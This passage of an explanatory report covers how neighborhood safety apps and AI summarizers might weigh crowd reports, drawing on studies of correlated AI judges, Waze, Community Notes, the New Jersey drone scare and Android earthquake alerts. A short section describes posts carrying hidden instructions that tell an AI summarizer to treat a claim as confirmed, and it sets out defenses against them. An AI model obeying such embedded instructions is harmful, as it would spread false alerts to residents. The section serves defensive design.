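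On three of the four benchmarks, using only 20 questions with known answers to choose the single best agent beat every method of combining answers that Berti-Equille tested. A safety app should therefore get outside confirmation for a sample of its past incidents before it tries a more complex formula. Twenty would probably be too few for gunfire. At a base rate of 2%, a random sample of 20 evenings would most likely include none with real shots, so the sample needs to include extra incidents that police confirmed.

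### AI models as judges of several reports

An app might ask several AI models whether a set of reports describes a real event and count their votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then applied a formula from survey statistics:

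effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models counted as about 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority.

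Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes such shared errors to overlapping training data, similar designs and reused prompts, and models the dependence between errors directly. Models newer than Kohli's may have less similar errors, which a developer can check by running the formula on a few hundred labeled cases.

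AI models can also mistake copies for confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people, so the models could judge the claims only from the reports supplied. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when given one report and 90% when given three word-for-word copies from different outlets. Adding a note that all the copies came from one wire story made no significant difference to phi4.

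A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 64% of the false claims when given one report and none when given three copies and the note. But it mostly answered "false", and it treated true claims about invented people almost identically. Learning that three reports share a source is a reason to count them once, not to conclude that they are wrong. When Metales and colleagues let the model answer "unsure", it gave that answer for every claim with the note. This is another reason to give an AI checker an "unknown" label. Without one, it could mark a true warning as false because several neighbors had shared it.

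The most effective fix in the study was to show the model only one report from each chain of copies. On a stream of 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, this cut the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from around 60% to 9%, but it also lowered the share of truths accepted by 2.4 percentage points. Copies were harder to find when another AI model had reworded them. A text-similarity detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the AI rewrites. A test that checked the later report for new names caught most rewrites, but only 17% of naturally occurring reports derived from the same source.

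Models also make little use of a source's reliability. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.09 between how much a source changed models' judgments and an outside measure of that source's reliability. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at weighing sources by reliability. It is therefore safer to have the model extract the details of each report and flag likely copies, and to have ordinary code do the multiplication with the measured ratios.

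### How Waze scores drivers' reports

The traffic app Waze combines reports of crashes, potholes and other road hazards using simple published rules. Each alert has a reliability score from 0 to 10, which depends on the reporter's experience level and on other drivers' reactions. It starts at 5 and rarely goes lower. A separate confidence score uses only reactions from drivers on the road:

confidence = (10 × comments + 10 × thumbs up − 10 × "not there") ÷ 20, up to a maximum of 5

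On Waze, two thumbs up give an alert a score of 1, and ten give it the maximum. If an alert receives two "not there" reports and no thumbs up or comments, its score is −1 and Waze removes the alert automatically. The National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) notes that road agencies receive both scores with each event, in a feed that Waze updates every two minutes.

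A safety app could copy two strengths of Waze's design. Drivers who respond to a report have usually just passed the place, so they can check the claim instead of repeating it, and the "not there" option gives them an easy way to disagree. Waze also measures traffic speeds from phones, which provides evidence of a jam independent of any report.

Waze's alert scores are not probabilities, and Waze gives no accuracy rate for any of them. An alert with five thumbs up and three "not there" responses gets the same score as one with two thumbs up and no objections, although only the first is disputed. The formula also adds points for every comment, so a comment saying "nothing here" would raise the score.

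The removal rule works for potholes because they stay in place. Gunfire lasts seconds, so two people who arrive five minutes later and see nothing have learned very little about whether it happened. If a safety app used the same rule, those two people could take down a true warning.

### Community Notes: agreement across viewpoints

X, formerly Twitter, uses a different test for Community Notes, which are short explanations that users write about misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

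The algorithm, as Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe it, treats each rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful, and fits this equation to all of them:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

X's Community Notes software infers viewpoints from past ratings and places raters and notes on a single line, which in practice mostly reflects politics. If only one side likes a note, the software attributes the good ratings to viewpoint and the note's own score stays low. If both sides like it, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so the score rises. X typically displays a note when its score exceeds 0.40. A thousand approving raters from one side may therefore count for less than a small mixed group, which is a sensible way to treat people who tend to make the same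 mistakes.

This approach also produces many misses. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, examined 437,396 notes and found that only 10.0% were ever displayed. Of those, 30.2% later lost that status. Once a note was displayed, more people rated it, and raters whose views differed from the note writer's became more negative. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear. The notes that do appear seem to be accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that one study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines found 97% were entirely accurate.

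Agreement also takes time. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts and estimated that a displayed note cut later reposts by 46.1%. The reduction over a post's whole life was only 11.6%, because many people had shared the post before the note appeared.

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes to try to produce them faster. In June 2026, the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that users rated helpful enough to display, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on the system. Human raters still decide what appears. AI writers must also earn the right to publish, and their daily limit rises from 50 notes to 500 as their net success rate goes from 10% to 20%. A safety app could similarly have AI draft clarifications and people nearby judge them, as long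 as it never counts an AI draft as another witness report.

The viewpoint test is a poor fit for reports of possible gunfire. A note needs about ten ratings to reach helpful status, which takes too long, and people's politics have little to do with whether they heard a bang. The test could work better for posts about suspicious people, because residents often disagree about what counts as suspicious. An app could require approval from neighbors who usually rate such posts differently. Even then, agreement would show only that these neighbors found the post helpful, and they might all believe the same false rumor.

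### Coordinated false reports

People can fake independent agreement, either to spread a false report or to bury a true one. Columbia Journalism Review described a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate an accurate note as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status about a day later. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least 20 similar requests by that channel and one other. The campaign may not have caused the change, since almost a third of displayed notes disappear anyway.

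Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, tested the core Community Notes algorithm in simulations and found that up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could have crossed the display threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. X has since added a defense that recalculates a note's score using only ratings X requested from a random sample of contributors, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose who is in the sample, so if X asked 1% of contributors, they would need about 100 times as many accounts.

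X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, checks what scores would be without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. Phone verification makes extra accounts more expensive but excludes some honest users.

A safety app can adapt most of this. When several posts allege a shooting, it can ask a random selection of users near the mall what they heard, and weigh their answers separately from the volunteered posts. It can also check whether the same accounts have reported together before, while allowing for families and neighbors, who have innocent reasons to do so. These checks may miss a group that has never acted together and doesn't copy wording. Metales and colleagues consider such collusion an open problem.

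The app shouldn't discard a suspicious cluster, because a real shooting in a crowded mall would also produce a burst of similar posts, some from new accounts. Counting the cluster as one report keeps the probability at 17% in the mall example, which is high enough to justify checking. The same rule should apply to denials, so that ten coordinated "nothing happened" replies can't cancel a true report. A panic can also produce a burst of similar posts without any coordination.

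### Instructions hidden in posts

A post may contain text meant for the AI system instead of the neighbors, such as an instruction to treat a claim as confirmed. If a summarizer reads 20 posts together and follows that instruction, one author has influenced how it interprets all 20. The reports are then no longer independent, even if 19 honest people wrote the others.

The main defense against instructions hidden in posts is to process each post separately. For each post, the model can record the time, place, claims and provenance in a fixed form. Ordinary code then checks the form against the post, groups copies and applies the update rule. The model that reads posts should not be able to change another post's form, set a likelihood ratio or send an alert. A hidden instruction could still distort the form for the post that contains it, but that post would count as one report at most.

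The final summary needs the same protection, so the model that writes it should receive the checked forms, not the original posts. Developers can test this setup by adding a harmless instruction to one post in a set and confirming that the records for the other posts don't change.

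## When reports multiply without new events

Honest people can flood an app with reports of a danger that does not exist. After an alert, people look for the danger it describes and notice ordinary things they used to ignore. Some mistake those things for the danger, and their reports then seem to confirm the alert, which can prompt the app to send another.

### How an alert produces its own evidence

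Suppose the mall alert reaches 1,000 people. The next evening, 100 of them are listening for bangs, and two mistake a firework for a gunshot and post about it. If the app sends a similar alert for each post, residents write four posts the evening after that, then eight. By the seventh evening they are writing 128, although nobody has fired a gun.

The spread depends on how many mistaken reports each published report leads to. Here it leads to two, so the total keeps doubling until people lose interest or nearly everyone has posted. If the app showed each post to a quarter as many people, each report would lead to about half a mistaken report on average, and the first alert would lead to only one further report on average before the chain died out (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on).

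People on alert also notice more real events. A surge in reports can therefore reflect new events, kinds of events that always happened but were rarely reported, and mistakes. A panic can even cause real events. In New York in December 2024, some hobbyists responded to rumors of mysterious drones by flying their own, which led to more reports.

Lights in the night sky are especially easy to misread. Frohlich, Christov-Moore and Reggente (2025), in *Predictive processing frameworks for perception can explain recent drone sightings*, argue that a distant light is a point with no visible shape and nothing nearby to compare it with. The brain fills in the rest from what it expects, and the same point fits a drone, an airliner or Jupiter equally well. They photographed an airliner that appeared to be over a nearby town but was about 50 km away. A witness who checks a flight-tracking app may look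 only for planes overhead, find none and conclude that the light is a drone.

The paper is a theoretical argument without new experiments, so it shows how honest, intelligent people could make this mistake, but not how many did. It also offers a reason why corrections fail, which is that the witness remembers seeing a drone, while an expert's explanation comes later and in words.

### Moral panic and its critics

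The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in a 1972 book about fights between two British youth groups, the mods and the rockers, at seaside resorts. A moral panic is widespread alarm about a supposed threat, out of proportion to the evidence for it. Cohen described how newspapers exaggerated the fights, and how people then began to see minor rowdiness elsewhere as part of the same menace. He called this heightened attention sensitization, and it makes a safety app's reports multiply.

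Critics object that the label "moral panic" lets people dismiss a real threat without examining it. Cohen himself later wrote that the label does not mean that nothing happened, and the mods and rockers did fight. Whether a reaction is out of proportion depends on the size of the threat, which people often disagree about. A summarizer that announced a "panic" would be taking a side before it had the evidence. It can instead assess separately whether reports are multiplying and whether a threat exists, since both can be true at once.

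### The New Jersey drones

On November 18, 2024, people in New Jersey filed several suspicious activity reports about unidentified drones near important infrastructure. The FBI opened an investigation two days later. On December 3 it set up a tip line because calls about drones were swamping 911 centers. By December 14 it had received about 5,000 tips and judged fewer than 100 worth pursuing, according to an FBI official in the White House's *Background Press Call on the Ongoing Response to Reported Drone Sightings* (2024).

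Under 2% of the tips became leads, meaning only that investigators thought they deserved more work. The rest were not all proven mistakes, so this figure is not the share of tips that were right. The other findings are more informative. Observation teams and radar analysis established that every reported large fixed-wing drone was a piloted aircraft. Special radar that the Department of Homeland Security sent to the state detected nothing unusual. Very few reports came from pilots, who had the best view.

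The FBI also found that the sightings were densest along the approach paths to Newark, JFK and LaGuardia airports. This suggests that people were watching airliners, but those paths cross crowded areas, where reports of anything would be common. The official did not mention adjusting for population.

Matching individual sightings to individual aircraft gives stronger evidence, because the time has to fit as well as the place. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did this in an internal slideshow dated December 17, which Reason's *Newly Released Documents Show What the Feds Knew* describes:

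| What people reported | What the TSA found |
|---|---|
| Three drones near a medical helicopter's landing site | Three commercial aircraft approaching a small airport, flying straight at the observers and so seeming to hover |
| Drones near a nuclear plant | A military helicopter, a small propeller plane and flights from Philadelphia |
| A drone spraying "gray mist" | Condensation from the wing tips of a propeller plane in turbulence |
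| Nightly swarms over the ocean | Airliners making an S-shaped turn before landing at JFK |

#### Trained observers were in the loop too

Police emails and reports in The War Zone's *What Cops Saw Chasing Down New Jersey Drones* show the loop occurring among professionals. On the evening of November 18, a captain in Watchung told his officers about "rogue drone flights" over sensitive sites and asked them to report sightings. By the next afternoon, he and his chief were warning that the drones might be "military grade" and might carry explosives. About an hour after the second warning, a sergeant in another town reported a fixed-wing drone at around 400 feet.

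On November 25, a counterterrorism coordinator in Middlesex County asked patrols to "heighten awareness", though he said he knew of no sightings there. The next night, an officer in another county reported about ten large triangular craft following a highway, with red and green lights on their wing tips, as ordinary airplanes have.

These documents show that a police officer's report made after such a warning is not an independent check on it. They do not prove that the warnings caused the sightings, since real drones would also have led to both. The mistakes also had harmful consequences. The medical helicopter had to pick up an injured man at a different landing site, and by December 18 the authorities were begging residents to stop pointing lasers at aircraft.

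The panic began before the FBI appealed for sightings on December 3, since there were police warnings in November and 911 calls prompted the tip line. Reason dates the start too late when it calls the panic "self-inflicted" on the grounds that press coverage of drones near Donald Trump's golf resort followed the appeal. The appeal probably did increase the number of reports.

#### What remained unexplained

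Some sightings were accurate. The FBI official said there were "without a doubt" drones over New Jersey, most of them apparently legal. A military official on the same call confirmed that trained security staff had made visual sightings of drones over two bases, Picatinny Arsenal and Naval Weapons Station Earle. The military did not know who was flying them. On December 3, air traffic controllers at Trenton-Mercer Airport reported unidentified radar targets, the fastest moving at 150 knots, and the airport grounded its training flights. The War Zone, which had covered drone flights over military bases for years, saw no visual evidence of mass incursions over New Jersey but found some sightings hard to explain.

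On December 16, four federal agencies concluded that the sightings were a mix of legal drones, piloted aircraft and other ordinary objects such as stars, and posed no threat to the public. In January 2025 the new administration put more emphasis on real drones. Bloomberg Government's *White House Says There's No Problem With Drones Over New Jersey* (2025) quotes the White House press secretary as saying that the Federal Aviation Administration had authorized large numbers of them "for research and various other reasons". The two accounts agree that there was no danger but differ on how many of the sightings were misidentifications. More published evidence supports the December account.

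### A Danish scare and a doorbell in Georgia

On September 22, 2025, reports of drones stopped flights at Copenhagen Airport for four hours. Over the following days, people reported drones at other Danish airports and military sites. Nine months later, eight of the country's 12 police districts had reached conclusions, and none of the eight could establish with certainty that there had been illegal drones, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026). One district had used radar, phone data, video and witness statements, and could neither confirm nor rule out illegal flights.

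Copenhagen's police interviewed witnesses and reviewed video and data on air and ship traffic, according to B.T.'s *Københavns Politi præsenterer konklusioner af droneefterforskning* (2026). Poulsen's *Dronerne over Københavns Lufthavn* (2026) reports that they too could neither confirm nor deny that there had been drones over the airport. But the Danish armed forces, whose units had made about 200 reports of objects in the air, concluded in an evaluation that there had been drones over Denmark in several cases during that period.

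Investigators in New Jersey could often identify what people had seen, but those in Denmark mostly could not, so it is much less certain that the Danish reports were a "panic". The airport's closure does not show whether the sightings were real, because it was a response to the reports.

Reports can also multiply on a much smaller scale, on neighborhood apps. *Is the Next Misinformation Crisis Fear-Based and Local?* (Vo, 2022) describes a user of Ring's Neighbors app in Brookhaven, Georgia, who posted about a "suspicious character" at the door, then posted again seventeen minutes later about an uninvited person there. Two more posts with video followed that day, making four about one man who, as far as anyone knew, had only rung a doorbell. The user admitted to having "no idea" whether he was a salesman or a robber.

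In the sample of Brookhaven posts that Vo examined, 54% raised concerns about suspicious behavior. Several residents told Vo that the same handful of people wrote many of the posts on their local networks. A summarizer that counted posts would have reported several posts about one visit as a pattern, even though there was no citywide panic.

### Do safety apps make people more afraid?

If frequent alerts make people more fearful, they may also make them more likely to misread what they see next. Several studies have found that people who use these apps worry more about crime, but have not shown that the apps cause the worry.

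*Nextdoor use and support for aggressive policing* (Hopp, Ferrucci and Reeves, 2026) is based on a 2023 online survey of 1,806 adults. Frequent Nextdoor users were more concerned about crime, and that concern was associated with more support for tactics such as stop-and-frisk. Concern was highest among users with high levels of social trust, according to CU Boulder's *Nextdoor labor*, although the researchers had expected it to be highest among those who distrusted their neighbors. Hopp's explanation is that people who trust their neighbors take their neighbors' crime reports seriously.

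That is plausible, and it would mean that false alerts do the most damage in close-knit neighborhoods. But the survey questioned people only once, so worried people may just be more likely to join Nextdoor. Axios' *Nextdoor fuels crime fears in neighborhoods, study finds* opens by saying that the platform "is creating" exaggerated fears, then acknowledges later that the researchers could not establish this.

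Adam Fetterman, a psychologist at the University of Houston, came closer to isolating the apps' effect. In two studies, people who used neighborhood apps thought local crime was higher than non-users did, even after he controlled for actual crime rates. *Study finds neighborhood apps increase perceptions of crime rates* (Fickman, 2023) mentions a survey of 400 US citizens across 43 states. Controlling for crime rates makes it less likely that the difference arises because app users live in more dangerous places. But people who already overestimate crime may be more likely to install the apps, so "increase" in the university's headline is too strong.

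In *The Fear Factor* (Araujo, Chordia and colleagues, 2024), Ishita Chordia describes interviewing 16 adults in one Atlanta neighborhood and then surveying 64 across the country. All of them had a fear of crime that made their lives worse without leading them to take useful precautions. Interviewees said the number and content of safety posts could feed this fear. They also wanted updates on how incidents ended, because without them it was easy to feel that things were getting worse. These are users' own accounts from small groups chosen for being afraid, so they can suggest which features to test but can't show how common the problem is.

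The same article covers a separate analysis of 1,000 crime and safety posts that Nextdoor supplied. About a quarter mentioned only suspicious behavior and no specific crime. Only 28% used Nextdoor's guided form, which was built to reduce biased posts, so even a very good form would have left most posts unchanged. ChatGPT labeled the posts using the researchers' guidelines.

A company could test whether its alerts cause people to think there is more crime nearby by randomly assigning willing users to receive every alert, only confirmed alerts or a weekly digest, and later surveying each group. Random assignment would make earlier worries about equal across the groups. Researchers without the company's help could pay a random half of existing users to delete the app for a month. Surveying people before and after they join is weaker, because a burglary next door could prompt somebody to join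 and also make them more afraid. Any of these studies should also measure whether people missed warnings they needed, since an app could reduce fear just by hiding real crimes.

### Signs that a summarizer can compute

The drone case suggests four signs that reports are prompting more reports without new events. A real series of crimes can show all four, so each sign needs a further check.

**Reports rise only after coverage.** The summarizer can compare the number of reports before and after the first alert, news story or police appeal. This comparison was impossible for the tip line, which opened in the middle of the scare and had no earlier count. A real series of car break-ins can also produce a jump after an alert, because victims come forward when they learn that others were hit. Sorting reports by when the event happened, rather than when somebody posted, helps distinguish a real series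 from increased attention. If many late reports describe break-ins from before the alert, and doorbell video or a repair bill supports those dates, the series was probably real. If every event began after the alert, attention is a more likely explanation, though a real offender may also have started that day.

**Vague descriptions drift toward the publicized one.** Software can measure how similar each new description is to the alert and whether the similarity grows over time. Reports of one real burglar should also resemble each other, so similarity alone doesn't distinguish a real burglar from a panic. Details that nobody published are more useful. If the alert mentioned a white van and three later witnesses independently add a broken left taillight, they probably saw the same van. In a panic, reports tend to agree on the white van and disagree about everything else. New Jersey's witnesses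 described large drones, but some reported fixed wings, others four propellers and others triangles. An app can make this check possible by leaving one harmless detail out of its alert.

**Nobody finds a physical trace.** The meaning of this depends on how often a real event would leave one. If real events leave a trace with probability p, the chance that n separate events leave none is:

chance of no trace = (1 − p)ⁿ

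Suppose a car break-in leaves broken glass or a missing item 80% of the time. The chance that ten real break-ins would all leave nothing is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If a prowler leaves a trace only 5% of the time, the chance that ten real prowlers would leave nothing is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so finding nothing means very little. Both calculations assume that somebody looked each time. In New Jersey, the objects that people reported as crashed drones turned out to be irrelevant to the investigation, and drone-detecting equipment found nothing unusual. The equipment's results are better evidence than the lack of wreckage, because a drone that flies home leaves nothing on the ground.

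**Reports follow social ties.** An app has a record of which users it showed the alert to, and may also have a record of their neighborhood groups. If new reports come almost entirely from people who saw the alert, and spread from group to group instead of from street to street, the alert is probably producing them. But real thefts can produce the same pattern, because friends pass on the warning and then check their own cameras. The app can test this by checking for reports from people nearby who did not see the alert, for example because they had turned off notifications. If there was real gunfire, some of them should report it too, or mention it if asked what they noticed.

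Developers should test these checks on both past panics and real series of incidents before relying on them. A system that called everything a panic would score well on a test set made up only of famous panics. The set should also include real series that looked doubtful at first, and mixed cases, since a few real thefts can set off a hundred mistaken reports.

### What to do when the signs appear

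The app should stop treating new reports of the same kind as confirmation. It can base its estimate on the reports made before the coverage, because later ones may be little better than copies. It should still read every report, and a new kind of evidence, such as an injury, a shell casing or an unpublished detail, should trigger a check at once. The FBI handled its tip line roughly this way. Five thousand tips did not persuade investigators that there was a fleet of drones, but the investigators still followed up the most promising tips.

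An AI system's summary should also make clear that the number of reports has surged. If drone reports in a county rise from three a week to 140 after a police appeal, the summary should say "drone reports rose from three to 140 after police asked for sightings", which helps explain the increase, rather than the inaccurate "140 drones sighted". It can add how many reports investigators have checked and what they found. An app should be careful about appealing for more sightings, because the appeal also alerts people.

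Readers then need a base rate that matches the claim. According to the agencies' joint statement, reproduced by AAAE (2024), an association of airport executives, the United States had more than a million registered drones, and thousands were legally in the air on any given day. Seeing a drone is therefore unsurprising, but the number of airliners overhead matters more for judging whether a particular light is a drone. Neither the drone count nor the airliner count gives the chance that a drone is hostile. For the mall, the useful facts are how often police have confirmed gunfire there and how common fireworks are in early July.

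Specific explanations may help more than reassurance. Reason argues that publishing the TSA's flight matches, which relied on signals that aircraft broadcast publicly, would have done a lot to restore calm. The police chief in Clinton Township explained the "gray mist" only on December 31, nineteen days after the sighting, when reports were already declining. Frohlich and colleagues give a reason to expect less from such explanations, at least among people who believe they saw a drone. Trust was also low, with 78% of Americans in a CBS News and YouGov poll that December saying they thought the government was withholding information. But people can check a flight number and a time for themselves, without having to trust the agency that supplies them. Such evidence may also persuade the larger group who have only read about the drones and have no memory of a sighting to defend.

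*Are New Jersey's Mysterious Drones Really Back?* (Drachman, 2026) reported on December 5 that residents of Morris County were seeing the drones again. The Vice article relies on a Daily Mail story and on social media posts, including one from a Reddit user who said they might see two to ten on an average evening. It cites no new official finding, and it treats the hour-long closure of a New York airport's runways in 2024 as evidence that people had not imagined the drones. If a resident asks about the drones, an assistant should not count Vice and the Daily Mail as two confirmations. It could answer that some residents are reporting drones again, that these articles cite no official confirmation, and that investigators traced many of the 2024 sightings to ordinary aircraft. It should change that answer if radar data or a recovered drone shows that the new sightings are different.

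## Deciding when a claim may be amplified

The estimated chance of gunfire near the mall was 17% based on one resident's post and 95% based on three independent posts. Whether either figure justifies an alert depends on how much harm a false alert would do and how much a missed one would do. A 25% chance justifies waking people for a possible fire in their apartment block, but not telling a man's neighbors that he may be a thief.

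### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. An alert is wrong with probability 1 − p, so sending it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Silence has an expected cost of p × M. Sending is therefore the cheaper choice when:

(1 − p) × F < p × M

Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), and dividing by F + M gives:

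p > F ÷ (F + M)

The right-hand side is the amplification threshold, the probability that a claim must reach before the system shows it in a given way. Only the ratio of M to F matters, so a developer doesn't have to assign a value to a missed fire. The developer can instead ask how many false fire alarms residents would accept to avoid one missed fire. If the answer is four, M is four times F and the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%. At exactly that probability, there are four false alarms for every real fire.

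The table applies the rule to three kinds of claim, supposing that each could have a probability of 17%, 67% or 95%.

| Claim | Costs | Threshold | At 17% | At 67% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire warning | M is 4 times F | 20% | Hold | Send | Send |
| Ordinary crime notice | M equals F | 50% | Hold | Send | Send |
| Accusation against an identifiable person | F is 19 times M | 95% | Hold | Hold | Borderline |

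The decision on the fire warning, at 17%, is close. Sending it has an expected loss of 0.83 × F, while staying silent has an expected loss of 0.17 × 4F = 0.68 × F, so the system does not send it. If the developer thought a missed fire was five times as bad as a false alarm, rather than four, the threshold would fall to 16.7% and the system would send the warning.

The accusation is even closer to its 95% threshold. Before rounding, three independent reports with likelihood ratios of 10 give 95.3%, but ratios of 9.5 give 94.6%, which is too low, and nobody can measure residents' accuracy that finely. In the mall example, the 95% is only the probability that somebody fired a gun. If a witness who names the shooter has an 80% chance of being right, the probability that the accusation is true is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%.

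### Assumptions behind the rule

The rule needs good calibration, meaning that claims the system rates at 95% prove true about 95% of the time. If only 80% of them do, one accusation in five is false, although the threshold was meant to allow only one in twenty.

F and M also measure the difference between sending an alert and staying silent, so a serious event does not always have a large M. A burglary that ended yesterday was serious for the victim, but a push alert about it tonight protects almost nobody. A false report of a shooter at a school can send hundreds of parents rushing there and tie up the police. F and M are both very large in that case, so the threshold may be no lower than for a much smaller danger.

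The threshold depends on who gets the alert. Suppose 200 people are at the mall, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm to each recipient, and a miss does 4 units to each person in danger. Alerting only those 200 people gives F = 200 and M = 800, a threshold of 20%. Alerting 2,000 phones within a mile raises F to 2,000 but leaves M at 800, since the other 1,800 people were not in danger. The threshold rises to 71%. An app that can target alerts precisely can therefore justify sending them on weaker evidence.

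Adding up everyone's harms and benefits can let a small benefit to thousands of people outweigh a disaster for one. If 5,000 neighbors each feel slightly safer for knowing a suspect's name, their total benefit might exceed the harm to an innocent man who loses his job. Many people would reject that trade whatever the totals, so this rule works better for reports of fires than for accusations against people.

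### When better evidence is minutes away

The system can often wait for a check instead of deciding at once. Let D be the extra harm from delaying a true warning, and suppose the check will settle the question. Waiting costs p × D, because the delay does harm only if the event is real. Sending now costs (1 − p) × F. Sending at once is therefore better than waiting only when:

p > F ÷ (F + D)

This is the earlier rule with D in place of M. D is usually smaller than M because a late warning is usually better than none, so the threshold for an immediate alert is higher.

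Suppose that for an ordinary crime notice, a ten-minute delay does a tenth as much harm as a miss. The threshold for sending at once becomes 1 ÷ 1.1 = 91%, so a notice with a 67% chance of being true should wait, although it would clear the ordinary threshold of 50%. A fire spreads quickly, so ten minutes might lose three-quarters of the value of the warning. The harm from delay (D) is then three times the harm from a false alarm (F), the threshold is 25%, and a fire warning at 67% should go out immediately. At 17%, the fire warning should wait for the check, because waiting has an expected harm of 0.51 × F, which is less than that of sending or dropping it.

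Checks can be wrong, so a system deciding whether to wait for one should account for the mistakes that would remain afterwards. Some checks can't change the decision. If a fire report stands at 95% and a "nothing here" reply has a likelihood ratio of one-tenth, the reply would lower the probability only to about two-thirds. That is still far above the 20% threshold for warning, so there is no reason to delay the warning for that check.

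### How well Android's earthquake alerts work

Google's earthquake alerts combine many unreliable observations into one warning, and seismologists can later establish what happened. An Android phone that is plugged in and lying still uses its motion sensor to detect sudden shaking, then sends the data and a rough location to Google's servers. The servers look for an earthquake that would explain the pattern across many phones. According to the engineer Marc Stogaitis, the system declares an earthquake when a possible source fits the data with "high enough confidence" (Dumé, 2025, *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes*).

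If the estimated magnitude is at least 4.5, phones in areas where the system predicts light shaking receive a Be Aware notification. Phones in areas where it predicts stronger shaking receive a Take Action alert, which fills the screen and sounds an alarm even in Do Not Disturb mode. The system determines whether there is an earthquake before it uses severity to choose the kind of alert. An app that selects push alerts by severity alone skips the step of checking whether the reported event is real.

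*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone-based system that, over three years, detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and sent alerts for about 60 of them. It sent 18 million alerts a month across 98 countries. Among users who answered a survey, 85% had felt shaking, and 36% had received the alert before it started. People chose whether to answer, so these figures may not represent everyone who got an alert.

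*How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (Timmer, 2025) reports only three false alarms in roughly 1,300 events that led to alerts. Thunder caused two, and in the third, another system's alert made many phones vibrate at once. In each case, many phones wrongly detected an earthquake for the same reason, just as many residents can make the same mistaken report after hearing fireworks. In February 2025, a false alarm startled people across Brazil, and Google temporarily suspended the system there, according to PhoneArena's *Google's early warning system fail causes its deactivation in an entire country*.

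The system's worst failure was missing the severity of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Turkey at 4:17 a.m. on February 6, 2023. It estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. Ten million people could have received a Take Action alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning, but the system sent only 469, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. About half a million people got the quieter notification, which would not have overridden Do Not Disturb while they slept. More than 55,000 people died in that earthquake and another later the same day. Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and reran it on the first earthquake, and the system generated 10 million Take Action alerts. This is weak evidence that the change will work on other earthquakes, because the researchers tested it on the one that exposed the problem.

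A magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025 was a separate test. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Be Aware alerts had 99% precision, and that 90% of the people in the shaken area lived where a correct alert arrived in time. But the system slightly underestimated the magnitude, which made the area for the louder Take Action alert too small. Only 1% of the roughly 8 million people exposed to moderate shaking were in that area, and the alert arrived 7 to 18 seconds after the moderate shaking did.

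Most of those people had already received the Be Aware notification, which worked because the earthquake struck at lunchtime. Mousavi and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, acknowledge that the notification would have woken few people at night. A safety app should measure each alert level separately, because excellent results for quiet notices can hide a failure in the alerts that matter most.

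Changing the threshold trades one error for the other, but better data can reduce both. *A statistical approach to crowdsourced smartphone-based earthquake early warning systems* (2015) tested an earlier system on past earthquakes. The system issued a warning when a measure of phone activity passed a threshold. Two of its detections were false alarms, probably caused by how people were using their phones. The researchers expected that filtering out this behavior would let them lower the threshold and warn people sooner.

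### The case for speed and the case for restraint

Stogaitis (2025) points out in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that each second spent confirming an earthquake is a second less of warning. A crowd can also be faster than official instruments. In the April 2025 earthquake, phones along the coast detected the shaking before the official stations did. Within 30 km of the epicenter, 560 phones detected it, while that area had only two stations.

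When two powerful earthquakes hit Venezuela in June 2026, Android warned 11.4 million people, by Google's count, reported in TechRadar's *Google says Android's built-in earthquake warning system alerted 11.4 million people*. Videos show alerts arriving 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking, according to Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026). Only seven countries have government-run systems that can issue such warnings, Simon notes in an article for Harvard. In most places, people would therefore get no alert without a crowd-based system.

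These results come from sensors, not from people who might hear a bang and assume it was a gunshot. They show that a crowd can beat an official network, but not that neighbors' posts about crime would do so reliably. Raw information can still help people who know how to use it. EFF acknowledges, for example, that protesters relied on scanner traffic to protect themselves.

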